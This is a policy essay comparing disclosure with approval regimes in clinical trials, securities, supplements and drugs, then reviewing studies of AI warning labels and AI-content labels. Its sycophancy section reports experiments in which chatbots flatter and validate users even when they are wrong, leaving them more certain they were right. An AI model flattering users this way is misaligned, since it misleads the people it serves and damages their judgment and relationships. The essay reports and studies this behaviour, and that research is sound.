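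The law treats consent and committee review differently. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* notes that researchers may sometimes go ahead without consent in an emergency. An unconscious patient can't agree to anything, so the patient depends more on the committee's review for protection. A patient's consent, however, doesn't exempt a drug trial from review. The rules are looser when the risk is low, and American researchers can run many anonymous surveys without a full review.

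Review committees also have faults. *Clinical Trial Ethical Challenges in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* calls for better training in judging consent procedures and managing conflicts of interest. Emanuel and colleagues point out that American boards review the consent form but not the conversation, where people seem to learn most. Boards also make forms worse by insisting on standard legal passages, which average 463 words and require an 11th-grade reading level.

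The law requires expert review as well as consent when someone agrees to an experiment, and this matters to Flanigan's case for unapproved drugs. She starts from the right to refuse treatment, which needs no committee because refusing exposes the patient to nothing new. Ordinary website terms get no expert review, so a user who accepts them without reading is protected only by whatever other laws apply.

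### Should lawmakers give up on disclosure?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure is among the most common and least successful kinds of regulation, and that lawmakers should mostly abandon it. Each notice may look reasonable to the lawmaker who requires it, but people get too many to attend to them all. McDonald and Cranor's estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read privacy policies illustrates the problem. Many notices are also too long, and many readers lack the literacy or background knowledge to use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think shortening the notices doesn't solve this, because the choices themselves are complicated. Most people don't want to become experts in mortgages or data protection and would rather take advice.

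Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain why lawmakers keep requiring notices that don't work. Disclosure costs the government almost nothing and annoys businesses less than a ban would, so hardly anyone opposes it. Legislators can then feel they have dealt with a problem and neglect remedies that might do more. Ben-Shahar (2017) told Congress that simplified privacy disclosures would have no effect on consumers or companies. He advised members to look for something other than disclosure if they thought data collection was dangerous enough to need a law.

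The evidence on privacy notices supports most of this claim, but the claim goes too far when applied to disclosure in general. Chile's warnings changed purchases and recipes, and a message about fees in dollars reduced payday borrowing. Those disclosures were short, and each concerned a choice that people made repeatedly. The nurse's phone call also shows that people can learn about something as complicated as a cancer trial if someone takes the time to explain it.

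A notice may also be useful even if no customer reads it. A privacy policy is a public commitment, and American regulators can take a company to court for breaking it. Researchers could compare labels with policies only because both were public. These are good reasons to make companies put their practices in writing, but a regulator has to enforce the commitments, and a vague policy commits a company to very little.

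Another reply is that consent matters for reasons besides safety. Enrolling people in an experiment without asking wrongs them even if the treatment turns out to be harmless, because it uses their bodies for someone else's purpose. Asking first respects their right to decide, including when they decide badly or the extra information changes nobody's mind. On this view, a consent form could be worth keeping even if it never prevented an injury.

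I think this is right, but respect also requires some understanding. The veterans who didn't know they were in a study had signed a form, and I find it hard to see how their signing it meant their choice was respected. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude from the low scores that current practice is ethically questionable. Others may take some comfort that the freedom to withdraw is the best-understood point in Tam and colleagues' table, since people who know they can withdraw can still leave the study.

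Respect for choice doesn't settle whether the committee should keep its veto. Someone who agrees with Flanigan could say that a competent adult who fully understands a very dangerous trial should be free to join it. But only about half of participants understand randomisation, so whoever removed the veto would need some way to check that each volunteer understood the trial, which a signed form can't do.

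## What happened where disclosure was chosen instead of approval?

Clinical trials require both consent and expert approval, but in other markets American lawmakers have had to choose between disclosure and approval. Congress chose disclosure for new shares and bonds in 1933 and for dietary supplements in 1994. In 1962 it chose approval for medicines, requiring companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. These cases are closer to the choice about AI than food labels or privacy notices are, because approval was a realistic option each time.

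### Who decides whether a share is fit to sell?

Kansas passed the first modern law on selling securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) in 1911. By 1933, 47 of the 48 states had such "blue-sky" laws, according to the Heritage Foundation. Most provided for merit review, a form of approval in which a state official judges whether an offering is fair to investors and can refuse it if it isn't.

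The SEC (1997) listed the tests commonly used in the roughly 40 states that still had merit review. A reviewer might cap the cost of selling the shares, make insiders repay loans from the company, or require the founders of a young company to invest a minimum amount of their own money. Some tests limited the share price, for example to 25 times annual earnings, so a company earning $1 a share couldn't sell new shares at $40, even to someone who expected its profits to double every year. In 1980 Massachusetts stopped ordinary investors from buying Apple's first public shares because officials considered them too risky.

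Sommer (1973), an SEC commissioner, wrote in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* that Congress didn't want federal officials in the "uncomfortable role of passing judgment" on investments. The Securities Act of 1933 instead requires a company to file a statement of all the facts that matter to an investor, usually with audited accounts. Sales can't begin until the SEC declares the statement effective, but the SEC checks only whether the disclosure is complete, so a company can legally sell a terrible investment if it describes it accurately.

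Most states disagreed with this policy. According to *State Securities Regulation*, they reasoned that a company can disclose everything and still hide a fraud among the numbers and graphs. Critics of merit review called it paternalistic.

The 1933 Act didn't abolish state review, so many offerings had to meet the federal disclosure rules and also pass state review. Congress didn't stop the states from reviewing nationally traded securities until 1996, though many states had already exempted shares listed on the big exchanges. Studies of the 1933 Act therefore test whether federal disclosure added anything to the existing rules, not whether disclosure can replace merit review.

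### Did disclosure help investors?

In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), Stigler compared large new issues of industrial stock from 1923–28 with those from 1949–55, after the SEC had begun regulating new issues. He measured how each stock's price changed relative to the market over the next five years. In both periods, new common stocks lost about 18% relative to the market in the first year. After three years, the average loss was 44% for the earlier stocks and 27% for the later ones, but Stigler thought the Depression might explain the difference, since a third of the earlier issues dated from 1928.

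The results for individual stocks varied much less in the later period. After one year the standard deviation was 24 percentage points, down from 44. Stigler attributed this to the SEC keeping new companies out. Companies less than three years old made 38 of the 53 common stock issues he counted in 1923–27, but only six of 26 in 1949–54.

Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that better disclosure would have the same effect, because investors who know more get fewer surprises and are warier of risky new companies. The legal scholar Joel Seligman finds this more plausible. He adds that Stigler's published figures contained many errors. After correction, the later stocks did better on average in at least four of the five years, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Seligman also criticises Stigler for leaving out dividends, but Stigler had checked a small sample and thought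 including them would favour the 1920s.

Metzger noticed that both sides of the dispute had ignored the disclosure rules in force before 1933. A depression and a world war also separate the two periods, so the comparison can't settle much.

Benston (1973) used a better design to study the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required regular reports from companies already on the stock exchange. He compared companies that had published their sales figures before the law required it with companies that hadn't, and found no measurable effect on share prices. Sommer objected that Benston had looked at price movements around the filing of annual reports, when investors had usually heard the main figures weeks earlier. The duty to file could still be useful, because a company that must later file a report under threat of lawsuits has good reason to make its first announcement accurate.

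Binz and Graham (2020), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, made a similar comparison but looked at earnings announcements. If investors trust a company's accounts, good or bad earnings should move its share price more. After the Act, the price response to earnings news more than doubled among companies that had kept their sales secret and hardly changed among the others. This is good evidence that disclosure became more informative, but investors can be better informed without earning more.

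The best evidence of a benefit to shareholders comes from a 1964 law that extended the disclosure rules to large companies traded outside the exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares in the most affected companies rose by about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the time the law was first proposed until it took effect, these companies outperformed similar ones by 11.5% to 22.1%. The larger figures are less reliable because other events could have affected share prices over the longer period. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of company insiders, but the researchers suggest that disclosure made managers pay more attention to shareholders' interests, which would be comparable to a manufacturer reformulating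 a product.

### How can a report that few people read protect investors?

Most individual investors rarely looked at SEC filings, as Sommer admitted. They may benefit anyway because analysts and fund managers read the filings and trade on what they find. If a filing contains bad news, professionals sell and the price drops, so an investor who has read nothing at least pays less for the shares.

Independent auditors check the accounts in the filings. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the auditors who certified its accounts and the banks that sold the shares, so all of them have a reason to keep the filings honest. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

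Sommer describes how Penn Central, a railway company close to collapse, wanted to raise money by selling bonds, but a lawyer for the banks arranging the sale insisted on full disclosure. The company cancelled the sale, which probably saved investors millions of dollars. Sommer also says companies often dropped questionable deals with insiders because they would have had to report them.

These checks can fail. Companies pay their own auditors, and Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts for years before the energy company went bankrupt in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors.

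The main victims of a bad investment are the people who bought it, although a large enough crash also puts other people out of work. In that respect securities resemble an AI system that a company buys for its own use. But nothing in the AI market works quite like a share price, which can reflect bad news that only experts have read. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot, the subscription doesn't get cheaper, and the finding protects users who haven't heard about it only if the developer fixes the flaw.

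### What did the supplement law put in place of approval?

Before 1994 the FDA tried to require approval for some supplement ingredients by treating them as food additives. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act (DSHEA) ended that. A company that uses an ingredient introduced after October 1994 must notify the FDA and give a reason to think the ingredient is safe, such as a history of use, but doesn't have to test the product. The FDA can act against an unsafe supplement only once it is on sale. The number of supplement products grew from about 4,000 in 1994 to more than 55,000 in 2012.

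The law lets a label claim that a product supports a normal function of the body, such as memory, but not that it treats a disease. Next to such a claim, the label must carry a disclaimer that begins, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." Buyers learn from this disclosure only that the FDA hasn't checked the claim, and the law doesn't require anyone to find out what a check would show.

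*Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller et al., 2015) estimated from ten years of records at 63 American hospitals that supplements caused about 23,000 emergency visits a year, of which about 2,150 led to a hospital stay. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers left out deaths and counted only cases in which the doctor blamed a supplement. Weight-loss and energy products accounted for 72% of the visits for chest pain, palpitations or a racing heart, and most of the patients with those symptoms were aged 20 to 34.

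The herbal products industry replied that the figures show supplements are relatively safe (NutraIngredients-USA, *AHPA NJEM ER visits study actually demonstrates the relative safety of supplements*). It has a point, since about half of American adults take supplements and the estimate is therefore roughly one visit a year for every 6,500 adult users. Medicines, which the FDA does approve, cause over a million emergency visits a year. But the FDA approves a risky medicine because trials show that it helps people, and even a small risk isn't worth taking for a supplement that does nothing.

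Besides users, the pills harmed young children who found them while nobody was watching. These children accounted for about a fifth of the visits. A warning on the bottle doesn't help a toddler who can't read it. Child-resistant caps do help, but federal rules require them only for supplements that contain iron.

### Do people understand the disclaimer?

Disclaimers saying that the FDA hasn't evaluated a dietary supplement mostly don't change how consumers judge it. *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, in the Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, summarises a research review which found that consumers either didn't notice the disclaimer or said it made no difference to them. In randomised tests, people judged products much the same with or without it, and many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it hadn't. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, adds that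 many people thought the disclaimer was there to protect the company legally. People did think a product was safer when they were told that the FDA had approved it.

People can learn how the law works, but a sentence in small print is a poor way to teach them. In an experiment that taught people about the law properly, they then rated supplements as less safe and less effective.

The claim on a label is much more persuasive than the disclaimer beside it. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, invented a supplement called Viadin H and gave it different labels. About 40% of people who saw a label about the heart thought the supplement would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with about 20% of those who saw a label about the brain. Many buyers evidently think "heart health" means that a product prevents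 heart attacks, although it has no such meaning in law.

The disclaimer may also become harder to notice. The FDA acknowledged in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced the rule requiring the disclaimer on every label panel that carries a claim. It expects to drop the rule and is not enforcing it in the meantime.

### Hidden drugs and the ephedra ban

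Some supplements contain prescription drugs that aren't on the label, so buyers can't avoid them by reading it. *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice* cites an American study that identified 776 adulterated products between 2007 and 2016, mostly for weight loss or sexual enhancement. The drugs included sibutramine, a diet pill that its maker withdrew from the US market in 2010 because of heart risks. The study doesn't show what share of all supplements is contaminated, since inspectors tend to test products they already suspect.

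Ephedra shows how long it can take to remove a product after it goes on sale. The herb contains stimulants and was popular for weight loss. In 1997 the FDA proposed dose limits and warnings, but it withdrew most of the plan in 2000 after critics attacked the evidence. Metabolife, which sold a leading ephedra product, had received more than 14,000 complaints about health problems but didn't hand them over to the FDA until 2002. The FDA's ban took effect in 2004, and a manufacturer fought it in court until 2006. Poison centres recorded over 10,000 cases involving ephedra in 2002 and 180 in 2013, though sales were already collapsing before the ban.

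The burden of proof caused much of the delay. A drug company must show that its product is safe, but the FDA had to show that ephedra was dangerous, and the best evidence was in the seller's files. Congress partly fixed this in 2006. As *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* explains, supplement companies must now report serious harms to the FDA within 15 days of hearing about them.

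Many people choose supplements without an expert's help. *Knowledge Gaps and Educational Interventions in Dietary Supplement Regulations Among Resident Physicians* reports that health professionals recommend less than a quarter of the supplements people take, and that about a third of users don't discuss their supplements with one. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes a supplement is unlikely to connect it with the patient's symptoms.

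Of the three markets, supplements are the most like consumer chatbots. People choose the product themselves, the seller decides how much to test it, and a short disclaimer sits beside much more attractive claims. Chatbots have the advantage that a developer can correct a fault for all users at once, whereas bottles of ephedra already sold stay in people's cupboards. But the developer must first learn about the fault, and someone harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice may never realise that the advice was the cause.

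### Did proof of efficacy make medicines better?

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but doctors and patients judged for themselves whether it worked. In 1962 Congress also required evidence of efficacy from well-controlled trials. The immediate cause was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by asking for more evidence of safety. But the manufacturer had given it to over 1,000 American doctors to try out, and many of them didn't tell their patients it was experimental.

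The old safety rule therefore succeeded in the thalidomide case, and the case doesn't show whether the new efficacy rule was worthwhile. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that it wasn't. The Friedmans relied on this study, as did Klein and Tabarrok. Using the pattern before 1962, Peltzman estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the roughly 16 they did introduce.

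A drop like that could be good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. To check, Peltzman compared how well drugs sold in the years after their launch. If many drugs introduced before 1962 hadn't worked, doctors should have found out and stopped prescribing them, so their sales should have held up worse than those of later drugs. He found little difference, and concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

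Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, in other countries as well as the United States. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold anyway, tighter regulation still halved the number of new drugs per dollar. That is a serious loss, though smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

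Peltzman's test of quality is weaker. It assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, which is often very hard. Most people with a cold get better within a week, so a useless cold remedy will seem to work for most people who take it. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Nearly a third of the products had failed, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Some may have worked and failed only for lack of good trials, but without such trials nobody could have known whether they worked.

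The 1962 law probably both delayed or prevented useful drugs and removed many useless ones. Doctors had failed to spot the useless drugs, which is worrying for AI. They had medical training and saw hundreds of patients, while a person who asks a chatbot about a cough sees one case and will usually recover whatever the chatbot says.

### Who informs patients when a use isn't approved?

American patients can legally take drugs for uses the FDA hasn't approved. The most common way is off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for another use. Since 2018, a federal "right-to-try" law has also let people with life-threatening illnesses take some drugs the FDA hasn't approved for any use.

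| | What the FDA has reviewed | Who informs the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Safety and efficacy for that use | The doctor, plus an FDA-reviewed label |
| Off-label use | Safety and efficacy for another use | The doctor, who usually needn't mention that the use is unapproved |
| Right to try | Whether trials in people could begin | The doctor, using a consent form whose contents the law doesn't specify |

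Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for widely used drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that about three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Patients may not hear that a use is off-label because their doctors often don't know. In a survey by Chen, Wynia and colleagues (2009), American doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a given use only about 55% of the time.

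Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec to see how often drugs harmed them. Off-label prescriptions caused 19.7 harmful reactions per 10,000 patient-months, compared with 12.5 for approved uses, but the rate was only 13.2 when good evidence supported the off-label use. The comparison isn't perfect, because patients who get unusual prescriptions may differ from others, but it suggests that the extra harm came from a lack of evidence rather than of official approval.

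Klein and Tabarrok see off-label prescribing as a sign that doctors can manage without the FDA's ruling on efficacy. The Quebec results partly support this view. But every off-label drug has already passed FDA review for some other use, so doctors start with a tested dose and a list of known side effects. People nearly always use general-purpose AI off-label, in the sense that they give it tasks its developer never tested. They usually have neither an expert like a doctor to guide them nor an earlier approval to rely on.

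Right to try goes further. The drug must have finished the first phase of human trials, which typically involves fewer than 100 people and provides little evidence of whether the drug works. The patient must have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial. The company can refuse to supply the drug, and the law largely protects companies and doctors from being sued. Most of the risk therefore falls on the patient, who may reasonably accept it because the alternative is death. Montana has since allowed people who aren't dying to take experimental drugs, which brings it close to what Flanigan proposed.

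Few patients have used the federal right-to-try law, and the FDA was rarely an obstacle before it passed. Under an older program, expanded access, the FDA allows more than 99% of requests to use an unapproved drug, after a short review. In about a tenth of cases it also recommends a change, such as a different dose or closer monitoring. It can do this because it has confidential results from other patients, which the doctor may not have seen. Patients who use right to try instead lose that advice, and a consent form can't replace it if the person who wrote the form hasn't seen the data.

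## Do warnings change how people use AI?

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Like the disclaimer on a supplement bottle, the notice gives no information about the particular claim beside it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice paragraphs with different AI disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and people generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw.

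High trust in a chatbot is reasonable if the chatbot is usually right. A good warning would make people doubt the wrong answers and still believe the right ones, which is harder than making them suspicious of every answer.

### Warning people about flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with an AI. Those whose AI was sycophantic felt more sure that they were right and were less willing to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would use it again, so people can like sycophancy even though it harms them.

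Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before they collected data. The 2,610 participants had all been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each discussed the dispute over eight turns with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

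One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second included a sycophancy warning: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the other two groups differed from people who saw no banner.

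| | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

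These are small changes. If trust follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.18 standard deviations moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. People who saw the warnings thought slightly less of the chatbot, but the researchers couldn't show that its advice influenced them any less. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels give a false sense of protection.

The contrast between what people thought of the chatbot and how it affected them may be less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 for objectivity that did count as significant. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15, and the data on feeling in the right don't rule out an improvement of about 0.2. The evidence is firmer on repairing the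 conflict, where the strongest warning could have helped by at most 0.09.

The study also covers just one conversation with one model, which dates from November 2024. It measured what people said they intended to do, and someone who ticks "I should apologize" may never apologize. People who saw the warning every day might take it in, or they might stop noticing it, as they do with privacy notices.

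The model in this study also flattered people because it was instructed to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic in its wording, yet its advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. A more sycophantic version still moved people away from their leanings, but by less. Everyday sycophancy may therefore do less damage than the laboratory version, although the paper acknowledges that politics and conflicts between groups could be different.

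Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, tried warning labels in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political topics, including gun control and abortion.

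### Why is flattery hard to discount?

Warnings are meant to make people think again, but flattery may work mainly through feelings. Neither of the explicit banners made people feel less understood or validated by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

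PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even perfectly rational users developed false beliefs while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Warning them didn't solve the problem. Real people may behave differently, but a user who knows that a chatbot sometimes flatters still can't tell whether "you did nothing wrong" is flattery or a fair judgment. The clients in Cain's coin-jar experiment had a similar problem.

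Warnings could still work by influencing developers. People who saw the explicit banners said they were less likely to return, and if they really left, the developer would have a reason to make the model less sycophantic. But users tend to prefer sycophantic AI, so a developer might lose more customers by reducing the flattery than it would lose because of the warnings. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little evidence that market forces push models towards more harmful flattery.

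Changing the model avoids the need to persuade users. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that rephrasing a user's statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to flatter. The researchers who ran the experiments described in *Scientific American* want audits to measure a model's sycophancy before its public release.

### Does an AI label help people judge what is true?

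Several governments require labels on AI-generated content. An accurate label can still mislead, because it indicates that AI generated a picture or article, not whether the claim in it is true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw the AI images labeled "AI-Generated". For one group, the researchers deliberately put some labels on the wrong posts.

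The labels helped a little with the posts that lawmakers worry about most, which are false claims with AI images. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

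They seem to have taken the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". An old photograph with a dishonest caption then looks more trustworthy because other pictures carry a warning. This mistake will do more harm as AI illustrations become common in honest articles.

An AI label on a news article affected readers' opinion of the article more than their opinion of its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had written it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it.

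This doesn't necessarily mean the note failed. The text was the same with and without it, so readers had no new reason to change their minds about the policy. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The note had less effect on people who first read a short explanation of the technology, so it may well have less effect now.

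### When people believe the warning

Some warnings change people's minds a good deal. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on an issue such as whether rent control works or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

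Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of participants who completely gave up the mistaken view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the strongest one. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote more and argued more.

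This political warning probably worked better than the sycophancy banners because it gave people a reason to resist something they already disagreed with, rather than something they wanted to hear. It also had a larger effect than a general notice that AI models have biases which developers try to correct.

But the warning made people less receptive to an argument that most economists think is right. The same 28% effect would have been a success if ChatGPT's argument had been false. A warning about a source makes people resist all of its claims, so whether the warning helps depends on how often the source is wrong.

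A short lesson can have a similar effect. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a brief introduction.

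Students who had the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct ones, compared with 19% for the others, and that difference was significant. On average, they misjudged 3.4 of the eight recommendations, and the others misjudged three.

The balance would be worse with a more accurate chatbot. If students reacted the same way to one that was right 90% of the time, then over 100 puzzles the lesson would stop them from accepting about one wrong answer but lead them to reject about 16 correct answers they would otherwise have accepted. They would then have to work out some of those puzzles themselves.

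The study had so few students that it could have missed a real benefit. Still, Peters and Scharlau got a similar result when people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*.

Other lessons have worked. Puppart and Aru cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports on a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15. Afterwards, the pupils gave better answers in a science task, asked the AI more follow-up questions and were better at judging whether it was right. The extra time may explain the difference, just as longer discussions helped in medical trials. Giving every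 chatbot user two hours of teaching would be hard, but schools could do it for their pupils.

### A warning about this answer

A warning is more useful if it points to the answers that need checking. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets five wrong, and checking an answer takes two minutes. A "may make mistakes" banner applies equally to all 100 answers, so a user who takes it seriously has to check them all, which takes 200 minutes, or 40 minutes per error. Now suppose the chatbot marks ten answers as doubtful, and four of the five errors are among them. The user can find those four in 20 minutes, or five minutes each. Many people who would never check all 100 answers would check the ten marked ones.

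Timing probably matters too. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people's reliance on AI depends more on recent errors and situational cues than on a settled level of trust. A banner that looks the same in every conversation is a weak cue, so it probably has little effect on reliance.

Experiments give some evidence that specific signals help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if it came with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Puppart and Aru cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who significantly reduced over-reliance by warning people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

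Links to sources also help people reject wrong answers without making them less willing to accept right ones. Explanations are less effective because they raise trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. But a link can reassure someone who never opens it, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer.

Like image labels, all of these signals can make users more confident in the errors left unmarked. In the example above, a user who has learned to rely on the marks will trust the unmarked fifth error more than before. A chatbot can mark only the errors that it, or a separate check, can detect. Sycophancy is especially hard to detect because there is often no agreed answer to who was right in a quarrel.

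Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists two methods: delaying the AI's recommendation and asking users to decide before they see it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that such designs may reduce over-reliance but take effort. That effort may be acceptable in a hospital, where mistakes can do serious harm and the employer can require it. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time can switch to one without the extra step.

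Giving people a reason to be careful isn't enough to stop AI from misleading them. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants could consult a model that researchers had chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. Paying people for accuracy raised their score from 9% to 16%, but people without AI scored 27%.

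### Children and people in crisis

Friedman's and Flanigan's case for letting competent adults choose doesn't apply to a 12-year-old, and it is doubtful for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. A child may know that a chatbot is a machine and still treat it as a best friend. Parents can decide for a child, but they usually aren't there during the conversation. A person in crisis may read a warning and be unable to act on it.

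California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, was written with such users in mind. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. As passed, it requires operators to tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours during long conversations, remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

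Other parts of the law regulate what the chatbot does. Operators must have a procedure to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must take reasonable steps to stop it from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The notice that a chatbot isn't human helps anyone who thinks a person is typing. It probably does little for people who already know. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a basic banner with almost the same message on such people and detected no effect. Their participants were adults in a single short chat, though, and the banner didn't suggest a break. A reminder that interrupts a teenager after three hours might do more. But a child who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might never see it, depending on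 how the operator counts a continuing conversation.

Reminders could also do some harm. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI messages can help people feel heard, but less so when they are labeled as coming from AI. A lonely teenager who loses that comfort might go back to friends, but one without friends might feel worse.

The rules on self-harm and sexual content, like the limits on credit card fees, don't depend on the user's judgment in the same way. The crisis referral is partly an exception, because the user still has to act on it, but it is specific and appears when the user needs it. A bill in New York's 2025–26 session, S9051B, proposed going further by prohibiting AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Somebody would have to decide which features are unsafe, just as somebody had to set Chile's sugar limits.

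## Can users rely on what AI developers disclose?

*Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) describes a US Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested "scorecards and nutrition labels" for AI companies. Chile's officials could measure the sugar in a cereal before deciding how much was too much, but it isn't obvious what an AI label should report, and in most cases the company selling the model would do the measuring.

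### Why is safety harder to measure than sugar?

A chatbot's error rate depends on what people ask it, unlike the sugar in a bowl of cereal, which is the same whoever eats it. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of cooking questions wrong and 20% of questions about combining medicines. If 99 of every 100 questions are about cooking and the other is about combining medicines, its average error rate is about 1.2%. A label with that figure would be accurate but would badly mislead someone who asks only about medicines. The developer could publish a separate figure for each use, but people use chatbots for thousands of purposes, and few would read a label that long.

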